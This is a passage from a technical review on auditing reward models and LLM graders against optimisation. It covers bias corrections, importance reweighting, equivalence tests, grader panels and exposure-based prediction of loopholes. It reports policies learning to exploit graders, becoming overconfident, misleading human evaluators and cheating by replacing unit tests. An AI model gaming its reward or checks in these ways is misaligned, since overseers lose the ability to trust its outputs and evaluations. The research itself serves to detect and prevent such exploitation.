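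Corrections usually change the score's scale. In the example, the score's standard deviation in the audit set falls from 1.73 to 1.41, so the corrected score also puts less optimisation pressure on the policy. A correction can instead increase the standard deviation if the removed feature partly cancelled the others. In one of Lamparth and colleagues' examples, length has a weight of 0.5 and is negatively correlated with the other two features, and removing it raises the standard deviation from 1.12 to 1.41.

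To separate the two effects, a developer can multiply the corrected score by a constant that restores its original standard deviation. In the normal example this constant is 1.22, and average confidence and average quality after optimisation are both 2.45 instead of 2.0. The case previously counted as a success now has a confidence drift of 0.45, which makes it a contaminated success. The overcorrection case becomes harmful substitution, although its quality loss shrinks from 0.6 to 0.15. The outcome therefore depends on the scale of the corrected score and on $\beta$, as well as on the correction itself. At a minimum, the developer should report the standard deviation of the scores before and after the correction.

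The scale of the scores also affects how fast a policy learns. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) reports that the variance of the reward across a policy's outputs strongly predicted how quickly training raised the reward. Within a fixed training budget, a more accurate reward model could therefore produce a worse policy if its rewards varied too little. In some settings, training on a proxy worked better than training on the true reward. This may help explain why ratings often trained better policies than true-or-false verdicts in Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

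This limitation doesn't affect every use of a grader. Best-of-N selection depends only on which output scores highest for a prompt, so doubling every score doesn't change the selection. Some training software also divides the scores in each batch by their standard deviation, which cancels any constant factor. But the strength of the optimisation then depends on how widely the scores vary in each batch, which a fixed audit set doesn't show.

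### How often corrections fail

The theorem proves that four suitable reference policies exist, but it doesn't show how common they are. A developer whose audit set closely resembles the reference policy's outputs might rarely see cases like those in the table.

Published work does little to help estimate the frequency. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 papers on bias corrections in preference learning. For five of the methods, true quality fell in at least one setting, though for two of these it fell only in tests run for the survey. Another twelve papers reported that quality improved after optimisation but did not report drift across a stated panel of spurious features. Their results are therefore consistent with both clean and contaminated success, and even with harmful substitution if the measure of quality was itself biased. The other thirteen did not measure the quality of the optimised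 policy.

In its own tests, the survey applied two published length corrections to five trained reward models. Each reward model selected its highest-scoring response out of 64 from a small Llama model, with and without the correction, and an automatic evaluation that adjusts for length compared the two selections. The correction that had nearly eliminated the pooled correlation between reward and length led to significantly better selections for two reward models, significantly worse selections for two, and no clear difference for the fifth. All five win rates were within two points of 50%. On school maths, this correction's largest effect was to reduce one reward model's accuracy from 71.5% to 67.9%.

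The second correction, from Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, removes a direction linked to length from the reward model's internal representation. It improved the choices for four reward models, with win rates of 51.5% to 54.4%, and made them worse for one, at 46.2%. In total, six of the ten combinations of correction and reward model got better, three got worse and one showed no clear change. The sample is small, and the evaluation may not adjust perfectly for length. The tests also didn't measure drift in other features, so the three failures could be due to overcorrection or substitution.

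Lamparth and colleagues also trained a policy with a length penalty, and it became overconfident and less accurate on factual questions. Harmful substitution can therefore occur in actual training, though the result comes from one policy model and one reward model.

Audit results still have some predictive value. Lamparth and colleagues describe an experiment by Wen and colleagues, who trained ten reward models on labels with different amounts of noise and optimised a policy against each, using other reward models as the ground truth. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and the optimised policy's results was 0.75 under best-of-N selection and 0.61 under reinforcement learning. Richer audits, such as those with more responses per prompt, raised the correlation by only about 0.05. An audit with this much predictive value can help in choosing which graders to test further. But reward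 models with similar accuracy still produced substantially different policies, so certifying any one grader requires stronger evidence.

### What follows for an uncorrected grader

The five outcomes all describe the effect of a correction. For an uncorrected grader, the relevant comparison is between the reference policy and the policy optimised against the grader. The theorem as stated doesn't cover this comparison, but the same reasoning applies with a small change to the example.

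Suppose the score is $2\phi_1 + \phi_3$, so the grader weights length twice as heavily as quality, and the audit distribution and $\beta$ are as before. The formula for the optimised averages implies that optimisation changes true quality by $2(1 + 2\sigma)$, where $\sigma$ is the correlation between length and quality in the reference policy's outputs. Quality rises by 2 if $\sigma = 0$ and falls by 0.4 if $\sigma = -0.6$, but the audit finds a ranking accuracy of 65% in both cases. This extension is the author's own illustration, but it agrees with a theorem by Fluri and colleagues, cited by Lamparth and colleagues, that a small average error in a learned reward does not, in general, guarantee that the policy optimised against it will be close to the best one.

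The best grader also appears to depend on the policy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* reports experiments in which the reward model that produced the highest true reward differed between language models. A ranking of graders based on one audit set therefore cannot be right for all of those language models.

For an accept-or-reject grader, the same problem affects the false-positive rate. In the earlier example, optimisation raised the share of one kind of overrated wrong output from one in 10,000 to 69%. If the audit set contains none of these outputs, the measured false-positive rate is zero. A certificate based on this audit alone would be badly wrong for the optimised policy. It would be correct if the reference policy never produced such outputs, because optimisation can't make a policy start producing them.

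### Reweighting an audit set drawn from the reference policy

The theorem requires the audit distribution to differ from the distribution of the reference policy's outputs. If the audit set comes from the reference policy itself, the auditor can see the correlations $\rho$ and $\sigma$ in it and use them. Lamparth and colleagues raise this objection to their own result.

The formula for the best policy says exactly how much more probable each output becomes, so the auditor can apply importance weighting. For each prompt, the average of any feature under the optimised policy is

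$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\phi_j \mid x] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[\phi_j\, e^{S/\beta} \mid x]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[e^{S/\beta} \mid x]}.$$

The auditor samples many outputs for each prompt, weights each one by $e^{S/\beta}$, divides by the total weight for that prompt, and averages the results over prompts. Repeating this with the corrected score and subtracting gives the drift in every feature. If the outputs have quality labels, the same steps give the change in true quality. With only one output per prompt, the weight cancels and the calculation returns the reference policy's average. The auditor also has to know $\beta$ and assume that training gets close to the best policy.

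In principle this removes the impossibility, because the auditor then estimates what the optimised policies would do. Whether it works in practice depends on how far optimisation moves the policy. Lamparth and colleagues warn that it becomes unreliable when the optimised policy concentrates on outputs that the reference policy rarely produces, but they don't say how soon this happens.

The following estimate is the author's own derivation. Suppose that the scores for a prompt are normally distributed under the reference policy, and let $s$ be their standard deviation divided by $\beta$. The weights are then $w = e^{sZ}$, up to a constant, where $Z$ is a standard normal variable. The effective sample size as a share of the actual one is

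$$\frac{(\mathbb{E}[w])^2}{\mathbb{E}[w^2]} = \frac{e^{s^2}}{e^{2s^2}} = e^{-s^2}.$$

This share is 78% at $s$ = 0.5, 37% at $s$ = 1, about 2% at $s$ = 2 and 0.01% at $s$ = 3. At $s$ = 2, 1,000 labelled outputs for a prompt give as much information as about 18 outputs from the optimised policy. In the normal example, the corrected score has an $s$ of 2.8 under all four reference policies, so 10,000 labelled outputs would give as much information as about three from the optimised policy. Under the same assumption, the KL divergence $K$ between the optimised and reference policies is $s^2/2$, so the share is also $e^{-2K}$. Training software usually reports $K$, which makes it easy to check whether reweighting is worth trying.

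Best-of-N selection is less demanding. If no scores are tied, the share is $(2N-1)/N^2$ whatever the distribution of the scores, and the auditor doesn't need to know $\beta$. The share is 12% for $N$ = 16 and 3% for $N$ = 64.

A reweighted estimate can be wrong even when the effective sample size is large. If an audit of 500 outputs happens to contain none of the rare wrong outputs, all the weights are equal and the effective sample size is the full 500, but the reweighted estimate of the false-positive rate is zero.

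Mild optimisation is easier to certify. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proves that optimising an imperfect score can reliably improve the unknown true reward if the penalty uses the chi-squared divergence instead of the KL divergence. Training with this type of penalty also improved the true reward in all of its benchmark environments for reward hacking. For the outputs to one prompt, the chi-squared divergence is

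$$\chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - 1\right)^2\right],$$

and the effective share from reweighting is exactly $1/(1+\chi^2)$. Reweighting therefore breaks down as this divergence grows.

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows how such a guarantee can arise. Let $r$ be the correlation between score and true quality among the reference policy's outputs to the prompt, and suppose it is positive. Measuring both gains in standard deviations under the reference policy,

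$$\text{gain in quality} \ge \frac{\text{gain in score} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}}{r}.$$

If the scores are normal and the policy is optimal under a KL penalty, the gain in score is $s$ and $\chi^2$ is $e^{s^2} - 1$. At $s$ = 0.5, the bound guarantees an improvement whenever $r$ is above 0.35, which a mediocre grader might achieve. At $s$ = 2, $r$ has to be above 0.96. The bound compares the optimised policy with the reference policy, so it can support a claim that optimising against the grader improved answers on average. It doesn't show that a correction helped, and it doesn't limit the false-positive rate or the drift in any feature.

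## Auditing the grader on outputs optimised against it

When optimisation moves a policy far from its starting point, reweighting old outputs no longer shows how the grader will perform. The auditor can measure this directly by optimising policies against the grader and labelling a sample of their outputs. This takes more work than a fixed audit, and it needs labels that stay reliable when wrong answers have become more convincing.

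### What the measurements can establish

Lamparth and colleagues also give a sufficiency theorem, which, like their impossibility theorem, covers any scalar score. Let $\Delta J$ be the difference in average true quality between the policy optimised against the original score and the policy optimised against the corrected score, and let $\Delta_j$ be the difference in the average of feature $j$. According to the theorem, $\Delta J$ and the $\Delta_j$ for every spurious feature except the corrected one are enough to distinguish success, contaminated success, bias substitution and overcorrection.

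The proof takes a few lines, because Lamparth and colleagues define the outcomes by these same differences. The technical assumptions are fairly mild. Scores, true quality and features must be bounded, no feature may be an exact combination of the others, and each feature must be able to vary while the others stay the same. The developer must also know which features are spurious.

The hardest condition to meet is being able to measure the true quality of both optimised policies' outputs. If one policy has learned to write wrong answers that fool the labellers, the measured $\Delta J$ can have the wrong sign, and the developer will then draw the wrong conclusion.

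The policies don't have to be exact optima. Lamparth and colleagues extend the theorem to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs without a separate reward model. They note that the proof doesn't depend on how the developer obtained the second policy. An auditor can therefore use policies from a real training run, but the conclusion then covers only those policies.

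Averages can also hide a change. Suppose half of a policy's answers are wrong, and it states both right and wrong answers with a confidence of 0.7. After optimisation, it states right answers with a confidence of 0.6 and wrong ones with 0.8. Average confidence is still 0.7, but the policy has become more misleading. The auditor can detect this by measuring each feature separately on right and wrong answers.

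### Running the audit

To audit an uncorrected grader, the auditor compares each policy before and after optimisation. To audit a correction to the grader, the auditor compares policies optimised with and without the correction. The other steps are the same.

1. Write down the feature panel, the tolerances, the sample sizes and the optimisation settings before generating any outputs. An auditor who chooses tolerances after seeing the drift can make almost any grader pass.
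2. Choose at least two reference policies of different lineage, such as models from different developers.
3. Optimise each policy against the grader, by best-of-N selection or a short training run. Use the same grader prompt, threshold and output limits as in deployment.
4. Collect outputs on new prompts from before and after optimisation. Mix them, and hide their source and the grader's verdicts from the labellers.
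5. Measure every panel feature on all the outputs, and obtain trusted labels for a random sample.
6. Report the change in true quality, the drift in every feature, the true-positive and false-positive rates, and the standard deviation of the scores.

Lamparth and colleagues recommend the second step because changing only the reference policy produced all four outcomes in their impossibility theorem. They also recommend fitting any correction on two audit sets with different kinds of annotators, such as humans and LLMs, and checking that both versions lead to the same outcome. If neither quality nor any feature changes, the KL divergence between the two optimised policies shows whether the correction affected the policy at all.

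Drift measured with one grader doesn't carry over to another. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on medical questions with the same rubrics but different prompted LLM graders. Average response length rose from 1,610 characters to 3,016 with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the grader and to 4,742 with gpt-oss-120b. With gpt-oss-120b, 97% of the responses reached the evaluation's limit of about 4,000 characters, and the trained model scored lower than the untrained one. Some of that loss may come from answers being cut off, so the audit should use the deployment's length limit.

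A grader can also pass by luck if it is audited with a single training run. Zhou trained Gemma 3 12B on its own verdicts five times with different random seeds. In three runs the false-positive rate rose from 0.54 to between 0.75 and 0.82, and in the other two it did not rise. If each run has a 60% chance of exploiting the grader, one run will miss the problem 40% of the time, and three runs will all miss it 6% of the time.

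### How strongly to optimise

Best-of-N selection is the easiest form of pressure to apply because it needs no training. Its strength has a simple formula. Rank the reference policy's possible outputs to a prompt by score, and let $u$ be the share that score below a given output. If no scores are tied, selection multiplies the probability of that output by $Nu^{N-1}$, so the KL divergence from the reference policy is

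$$K = \int_0^1 N u^{N-1} \log\left(N u^{N-1}\right) du = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

The divergence is about 1.84 for N = 16 and 3.17 for N = 64. It grows only with the logarithm of N, so matching a training run that ends at a divergence of 10 would take about 60,000 outputs per prompt.

When scores are tied, the formula gives only an upper bound. An accept-or-reject grader produces many ties. If it accepts 48% of the outputs to a prompt and the auditor picks at random among those, the divergence can't exceed −log 0.48, or 0.73, however large N is. The auditor should therefore select with the numeric score if the deployed system does.

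The auditor can get results for many values of N from one pool of outputs. With $M$ outputs per prompt and no ties, the output ranked $r$-th from the bottom wins in a share

$$\binom{r-1}{N-1} \Big/ \binom{M}{N}$$

of all subsets of size N. Zhou averaged over subsets in this way on 120 programming problems, each with 16 solutions from Qwen3 1.7B. The same model graded the solutions, and hidden unit tests supplied the truth. As N rose from 1 to 16, the judge–truth gap grew from 0.20 to 0.59, while the share of selected programs that passed the tests only went from 27% to 29%.

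Under best-of-N selection, the false-positive rate is hard to interpret because the grader itself selected the outputs it is judging. In the earlier example where selection with a large N raised accuracy from 40% to 75%, the grader accepts nearly every selected output, so its false-positive rate on them is close to 1. The share of accepted outputs that are wrong, here 25%, is a better measure of the user's risk. After a training run, the policy can generate one output per prompt for the grader to score, so the false-positive rate has its usual meaning.

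A grader that passes an audit at one level of optimisation pressure can still fail at a higher level. In the earlier example, one in 10,000 outputs was a wrong answer that the grader overrated. Best-of-16 selection would return such an answer on 0.16% of prompts and best-of-64 on 0.64%, compared with 69% for the policy trained with a KL penalty. An audit at N = 64 could easily pass this grader, although the grader would be useless as a reward for that training run.

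True quality can rise before it falls, as it did in Gao and colleagues' experiments with reward models, so an audit that stops before the peak will find only improvement. The audit should therefore apply at least as much optimisation pressure as the planned use. For training, it should match the number of steps and the KL penalty as well as the final KL divergence, because two runs with the same divergence can change the policy in different ways. Labelling outputs from a few earlier checkpoints shows whether the grader's errors are still increasing at the end of the run.

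### Showing that a feature has not drifted

It is a common mistake to conclude that there is no drift because a test found no significant difference. A small enough sample will give this result for almost any policy. Lamparth and colleagues' default rule has the same weakness. It counts a feature as unchanged if its measured drift is within about two standard errors of zero, so noisier measurements make it easier to claim "no drift".

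Suppose length has a standard deviation of 1 under both policies, and the auditor measures 50 independent outputs from each. The standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{2/50}$, or 0.2, so any measured drift below 0.39 passes the rule. A true drift of 0.3 would pass about two times in three. With 20,000 outputs from each policy, the limit shrinks to 0.02, and a trivial drift of 0.05 would fail.

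An equivalence test instead starts from a tolerance $\delta$ that the auditor fixed in advance, and asks for evidence that the true drift is smaller. If $\hat d$ is the measured drift, the auditor can claim at the 5% level that the drift is within the tolerance when

$$|\hat d| + 1.645 \times \text{standard error} < \delta.$$

This is the same as requiring the whole 90% confidence interval to lie between $-\delta$ and $\delta$. With a tolerance of 0.2, a sample of 50 outputs per policy cannot pass, because the second term alone is 0.33. If there is no true drift, about 540 outputs per policy give a 90% chance of passing. Using the same prompts for both policies and analysing per-prompt differences usually reduces this number. Most panel features need no correctness labels, so larger samples are practical.

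The tolerance for drift should depend on how much harm the drift could do. In an earlier example, the grader gave answers 0.06 too much credit per 100 extra words. An auditor who can accept scores inflated by 0.03 because of length would set the tolerance at 50 words. This is only a starting point, because length may affect the grader's scores differently once the outputs have changed.

How to correct for testing several features depends on the claim. No further correction is needed if the claim is that every feature on the panel stayed within its tolerance and each feature must pass its own test at the 5% level. If that claim is false, at least one feature drifted too far, and that feature had at most a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that all of them pass is also at most 5%. The same reasoning applies if every reference policy must pass as well.

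Requiring every feature to pass makes good graders fail more often. With six independent features that each have a 90% chance of passing, the chance that all six pass is only 53%. Raising that chance to 90% takes about 810 outputs per policy instead of 540.

An auditor who instead lists only the features that passed needs a correction, because each test adds another chance of a false claim. With six features, an auditor using the Bonferroni method tests each at 5%/6, or 0.83%, and replaces 1.645 in the formula with 2.39.

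Testing for the presence of drift can instead produce false alarms. If six independent features have not drifted and the auditor tests each at the 5% level, there is a 26% chance of at least one false alarm. Lamparth and colleagues do not correct for this because they would rather raise false alarms than miss a bias substitution.

### The hidden-anchor study

The grader may accept more wrong answers than before even if no panel feature drifts beyond its tolerance. In Zhou's study, which measured this directly with a hidden anchor, acceptance rose from 72% to 94% while accuracy stayed near 20%.

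In each round of training, the Qwen3 model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and graded them itself. DPO then trained the policy to prefer answers the grader had accepted over those it had rejected. After two rounds, Zhou checked the policy's answers to 1,319 separate test questions against the dataset's answers. Three runs gave similar results.

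In the run with the smallest effect, the false-positive rate rose from 0.65 to 0.91. The difference between the true-positive and false-positive rates fell from 0.31 to 0.06, so by the end the grader could barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A panel of surface features might not have explained this decline. The wrong answers the grader accepted were shorter on average after training, and were cleanly laid out but contained faulty arithmetic. When Gemma learned to exploit its own verdicts, its outputs became longer instead.

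The control runs used the same algorithm and data but rewarded exact correctness. Their accuracy rose by 0.03, and the judge–truth gap changed by less than 0.01. In the same comparison, training on the grader's verdicts raised acceptance by 0.14.

If $\theta$ is accuracy, $t$ the true-positive rate and $f$ the false-positive rate, the gap is

$$(1-\theta)f - \theta(1-t) \le 1-\theta.$$

This bound holds for any grader because no acceptance rate can exceed 1, though Zhou calls it falsifiable. Only Zhou's version that uses accuracy from before training could fail, if training made the policy less accurate. The informative result is how close the gap came to the bound.

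| Setting | Accuracy before training | Bound on the gap | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, reasoning suppressed | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning suppressed | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3 4B with written reasoning | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3 4B on TruthfulQA, a factual benchmark | 0.89 | 0.11 | −0.04 |

The largest gaps come from the artificial setting with reasoning suppressed, but a large gap also arose in the programming experiment, where a small model reasoned normally on hard problems. A grader with a small gap can still fail certification. In the third row, the gap was only 0.09 because few answers were wrong, but the false-positive rate after training was 0.54, so the grader would fail a certificate that allowed 5%.

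Zhou also proposes a risk score that can be calculated without optimisation, $f(1-\theta)$, the share of all outputs that are both wrong and accepted. It is 0.51 for the 4B model with reasoning suppressed and 0.31 for the programming task. Zhou uses it only to rank settings by how large a gap to expect. It is a weaker guide to the final false-positive rate. On a smaller sample of 128 questions, the 8B grader's false-positive rate started lower than the 4B grader's (0.44 against 0.65) but ended higher (0.93 against 0.89).

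### What can serve as truth

Outside school maths and programming, there is often no exact way to check an output. The auditor then needs labels that are more reliable than the grader's on the optimised outputs in particular.

Experts are the natural choice, but they can disagree about the standard, as the psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study did, and optimised outputs can mislead them. Zhou cites *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2025), by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, as evidence that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can teach models to mislead human evaluators. Suppose a grader accepts 30 of 100 wrong answers, and the expert mistakenly accepts 15 of those 30 but none of the others. The expert then marks 85 answers as wrong, of which the grader accepted 15, so the measured false-positive rate is 18% instead of the true 30%.

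An auditor can estimate how often experts misjudge optimised outputs by giving them such outputs from similar tasks with known answers. Experts will probably make fewer mistakes if they can look things up and if they work out their own answer before reading the model's. Zhou tested the latter on LLM graders but not on people.

A stronger grader is cheaper, but greater capability alone gives little protection. Zhou had other models score answers from the policy trained against Qwen3 4B. The table shows the share of wrong answers each model accepted in the run where the panel's rate rose least.

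| Grader | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Panel of Qwen3 4B, Llama and Gemma, all must accept | 0.44 | 0.55 |

Qwen3 14B is more than three times the size of the grader used in training, yet it accepted 77% of the wrong answers, so it would have been a poor source of truth for this audit. A better source has information that the grader lacks, such as a reference answer, the source documents or the result of running the code. Lamparth and colleagues also advise against an evaluator that shares its specification with the optimised reward, because its judgements will tend to follow the score. An LLM that applies the same rubric as the grader is one such evaluator.

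### Panels of graders

A panel either accepts an output only if several graders approve it or averages their scores. If the graders made unrelated mistakes, they would rarely all approve the same wrong answer. In Zhou's experiment, a panel of three model families that required unanimous approval still accepted 55% of the wrong answers after training, and it also rejected about 36% of the correct ones. Its average acceptance rate for wrong answers over three runs was 65%.

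Shared errors explain part of this failure. All three graders accepted 581 of the roughly 1,050 wrong answers, compared with about 497 expected from their individual rates if their errors had been independent. Most of the panel's false-positive rate therefore came from the high rates of its members, two of which accepted over 90% of the wrong answers. But the rates for Llama and Gemma had risen even though neither took part in the training, so wrong answers that Qwen accepted tended to be accepted by the other two as well. Errors overlapped more on the programming task, where three graders all accepted 16% of the wrong programs, 2.4 times as many as expected if their errors had been independent.

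Zhou also proves that changing the voting rule can't solve the problem if the graders all respond to how plausible an answer looks. If optimisation finds wrong answers so plausible that every grader accepts them, then a majority vote, a unanimous vote or any other rule that accepts when all members accept will accept them too. The result depends on every grader responding to plausibility, so it doesn't apply to a panel that includes a unit test or a grader with the reference answer.

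Using the panel as the training reward raised the unanimous panel's false-positive rate on the policy's answers from 41% to 73% and did not improve accuracy. The share of wrong answers accepted by Qwen3 14B, which was not on the panel, rose from 56% to 85%. A panel that does well on outputs optimised against one of its members may therefore still be unsafe to optimise against.

Liu and colleagues made better use of disagreement by excluding the outputs on which graders disagreed most. Training on the average of ratings from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1 produced a policy that scored 0.307 on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, compared with 0.338 for training on DeepSeek alone. Excluding the roughly 5% of outputs with the most disagreement raised the score to 0.347, though another LLM assigned all these HealthBench scores. On GPQA Diamond, a science benchmark with known answers, training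 with their best panel reached 41.2% and training with the best single grader reached 40.6%, a difference too small to show a clear benefit. Excluding disagreements also doesn't remove wrong answers on which the graders agree.

### Committing to an answer first

Changing how the grader works helped far more than adding graders. When Zhou told Qwen3 4B to recompute each solution independently and reject it if uncertain, the grader still accepted 71.9% of the trained policy's wrong answers. It accepted only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before making any comparison, although it could see the policy's answer in both cases. Its own answer was correct 97% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B improved similarly, accepting 3.5% of wrong answers when it wrote down its own answer first. These tests used only 128 questions, but hiding the policy's answer entirely gave about the same false-positive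 rate on the full test set.

A simple bound explains the improvement. If the grader works out its answer independently and accepts only an exact match, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. Its false-positive rate therefore satisfies

$$f \le 1 - q,$$

where $q$ is its own accuracy on the questions that the policy got wrong. Zhou puts this limit at 0.07 here. The rate of 0.719 under the recompute instruction is far above it, which shows that the grader's supposedly independent answer was following the one it had been shown.

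The bound also implies that the method will help less when the grader can't solve the questions the policy gets wrong. These tend to be hard, so a grader that solves 93% of all questions may solve only 60% of the ones the policy misses, which would raise the bound to 40%. Zhou's set-up was favourable because the policy could not reason, while the grader could solve most of the questions the policy missed. On the programming task with best-of-16 selection, committing first reduced the judge–truth gap from 0.38 to 0.23 for an 8-billion-parameter grader, but increased it from 0.59 to 0.64 for a 1.7-billion-parameter grader, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

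Zhou also trained policies on verdicts from a grader that solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer. In three runs, this grader accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, which puts the 95% upper limit on its false-acceptance rate at 1%. The method prevented exploitation, but the policies' accuracy at maths barely changed. It also requires answers that a program can compare exactly. For essays or medical advice, the grader could perhaps commit to a list of required points before reading the output, but Zhou leaves this to future work.

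## Predicting failures early and spending a limited labelling budget

A developer can spend less on auditing a grader on optimised outputs by first testing it on the starting policy's outputs. These tests can rule out weak graders and show which errors a policy is likely to exploit, but they can't show that a grader is safe. Once training starts, the developer has to decide which outputs to put through an expensive check, and how to keep one audit set unused until the end.

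### What the grader's starting accuracy predicts

Wang tested two explanations for how fast and how far a policy exploits its grader. One is the grader's accuracy, and the other is the capability gap, which is how much better the grader is at judging answers than the policy is at producing them. Wang measured both before training, using AUC for the grader's accuracy. AUC is the chance that the grader scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one, and it is 0.5 for a grader that guesses. The gap was the log-odds of the AUC minus the log-odds of the policy's accuracy.

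To measure the damage, Wang tracked

$$h = \frac{f - f_0}{1 - f_0},$$

where $f_0$ is the false-positive rate before training and $f$ is the rate during it. If the rate rises from 0.36 to 0.78, $h$ is 0.66, about two thirds of the largest possible increase.

Across 12 combinations of policy and grader, the AUC had a rank correlation of −0.69 with the average of $h$ over steps 101 to 150 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14), so policies tended to exploit the more accurate graders less. The gap's correlation with the same average was only −0.30, and its interval included zero. But the 12 combinations share policies and graders, and are too few to show that the AUC is the better predictor.

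Wang specified two comparisons of exploitation speed in advance, and both contradicted the gap explanation. One compared a 0.5-billion-parameter policy facing a 3-billion-parameter grader with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy facing a 7-billion-parameter grader. The first pair had the larger gap, so exploitation should have started no earlier there than in the second. But $h$ reached 0.5 after about 26 steps for the first pair, compared with 90 for the second.

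Wang also tried eight candidate predictors on eight of the combinations, looking for one that beats the AUC. The best was the calibration slope, which measures how steeply the chance of a correct answer rises with the grader's raw score. Its absolute rank correlation with the final damage was 0.95, compared with 0.76 for the AUC and 0.88 for Zhou's risk score. Wang then fixed the prediction formula and trained policies against three new graders as a blind test. The slope ordered two of the three pairs of graders correctly, and the AUC ordered all three correctly. A random predictor would order three graders correctly one time in six, so Wang calls the test inconclusive. The slope's earlier lead may have been luck, since the best of eight candidates on eight cases will usually look better than it is.

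A developer can use the AUC to drop the worst graders, but a high AUC doesn't justify a certificate. The grader with the highest AUC still had a false-positive rate of about 0.5 after training. Two graders with an AUC of about 0.70 on the same policy ended up with $h$ values of 0.80 and 0.98.

### Exposure: which error a policy will exploit first

The AUC gives no indication of which errors a policy will learn. A policy can learn an error only if it sometimes makes that error and the grader accepts it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, therefore multiply the two rates. If the policy writes $B$ outputs per training step, a share $p_k$ of them contain error type $k$, and the grader accepts a share $f_k$ of those, the exposure of that error type is

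$$E_k = B\,p_k\,f_k,$$

the expected number of rewarded errors per step. Here is an illustrative case with $B$ = 256:

| Error type | Share of outputs | Share accepted | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims authority instead of solving the problem | 2% | 61% | 3.1 |
| Asserts that a proof exists but gives none | 0.5% | 90% | 1.2 |
| Meaningless text | 4% | 5% | 0.5 |

A developer who ranks the loopholes by exposure would repair the first one first, whereas looking only at the grader would favour the second and looking only at the policy would favour the third. If exploitation takes hold after about 400 rewarded errors, the policy will reach that number in about 130 steps with the claim of authority and about 350 with the missing proof. The real times would be shorter, because each reward makes the error more common.

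Lyu and colleagues tested this on a policy with 1.5 billion parameters and seven LLM graders that compared maths answers with a reference answer. They studied 14 types of degenerate output, including those in the table. The original policy almost never produced them (19 times in 174,760 outputs), so the researchers added them at controlled rates to the data for a short fine-tuning stage. They calculated every exposure before training. The policy exploited its grader in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the first type it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. The type the grader accepted most often was exploited first in only six runs, and the type the policy produced most often was exploited first in only two.

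Ordinary accuracy wrongly predicted which grader policies would exploit more often. One grader had a balanced accuracy of 0.979 on the policy's own answers, and its base model had 0.933. On hard problems, policies exploited the more accurate grader in all three runs and its base model in one, because the more accurate grader accepted more of the degenerate outputs.

The 12 successes came from only three fine-tuned starting policies, so the ten later runs with predictions recorded in advance are a useful check. In six of them, the researchers planted two error types and chose the rates so that exposure and one of its two factors gave different predictions. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploited type in all six. In the other four, they blocked one type by rule, as a developer would after finding a loophole, and the predictions from exposure were correct in three. In two of these four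 runs, the blocked type was the one the policy had originally exploited first. The policy switched to another type, and exploitation began only 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 in the other.

The wrong prediction shows a limit of the formula. Lyu and colleagues trained with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which rewards an output for scoring above its group's average. The grader accepted 30% of outputs with the predicted error, but also 26% of the policy's outputs overall, so the error brought almost no advantage. An auditor should check whether the grader accepts outputs with a given error much more often than outputs in general.

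The same mechanism probably explains why exploitation occurred only on hard problems. In a group of eight outputs of which the grader accepts a share $q$, GRPO gives each accepted output a weight, called its advantage, of

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}.$$

This is about 1.9 when the grader accepts 20% of outputs, as it did on hard problems, and 0.7 when it accepts 64%, as it did on easy ones. An auditor should therefore measure exposure on the hardest prompts in the training set.

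Exposure predicts which error type appears first but not what happens later. In several runs, an error type that the grader accepted more often replaced the first one. The method also needs a list of error types, and ordinary mistakes such as wrong sums are harder to sort into types than meaningless text. The exposures of all error types add up to $B$ times Zhou's risk score, which ranks graders but doesn't identify a loophole.

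Rare errors matter less in short runs. No error type with an exposure below 1.92 took hold in the main runs, which lasted 300 steps. An error type at that limit makes up at least 0.75% of outputs, so a sample of 4,000, the size Lyu and colleagues used, should contain about 30 or more examples. The overrated output described earlier, which occurs once in 10,000 outputs, has an exposure of 0.026. It could still take hold in a long enough run, but it would take more than 15,000 steps to collect 400 rewards.

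### Where to place expensive checks during training

Once training has started, the developer can't tell from the acceptance rate alone whether the grader is accepting wrong outputs. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that the full training logs don't help either, because the grader's scores, and therefore the training, are the same whether or not the accepted outputs are correct.

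In GRPO, the effect of a label depends on the other outputs to the same prompt. If $k$ of the $K$ outputs in a group pass the grader and the rest all receive the same lower reward, the formula for the advantage becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{(K-1)(K-k)}{Kk}}.$$

With 16 outputs, the advantage of a passing output is 3.75 if one passes, 1.68 if four pass and 0.97 if eight pass. If all 16 pass, the group is tied and the advantage is zero. Checking such a group is useful only if it contains both correct and wrong outputs, because the check then separates them. If all the outputs are wrong, the check lowers every reward by the same amount, and if all are correct, it changes nothing, so the group stays tied either way.

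In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) turn this into a rule. At each step, the developer checks every passing output, starting with the groups that have the fewest passes, until the budget runs out. The researchers tested the rule on programming problems where a policy could cheat by replacing the tests. Each budgeted check ran the problem's real test suite. Training lasted 40 steps and started from a policy that cheated in about a quarter of its outputs.

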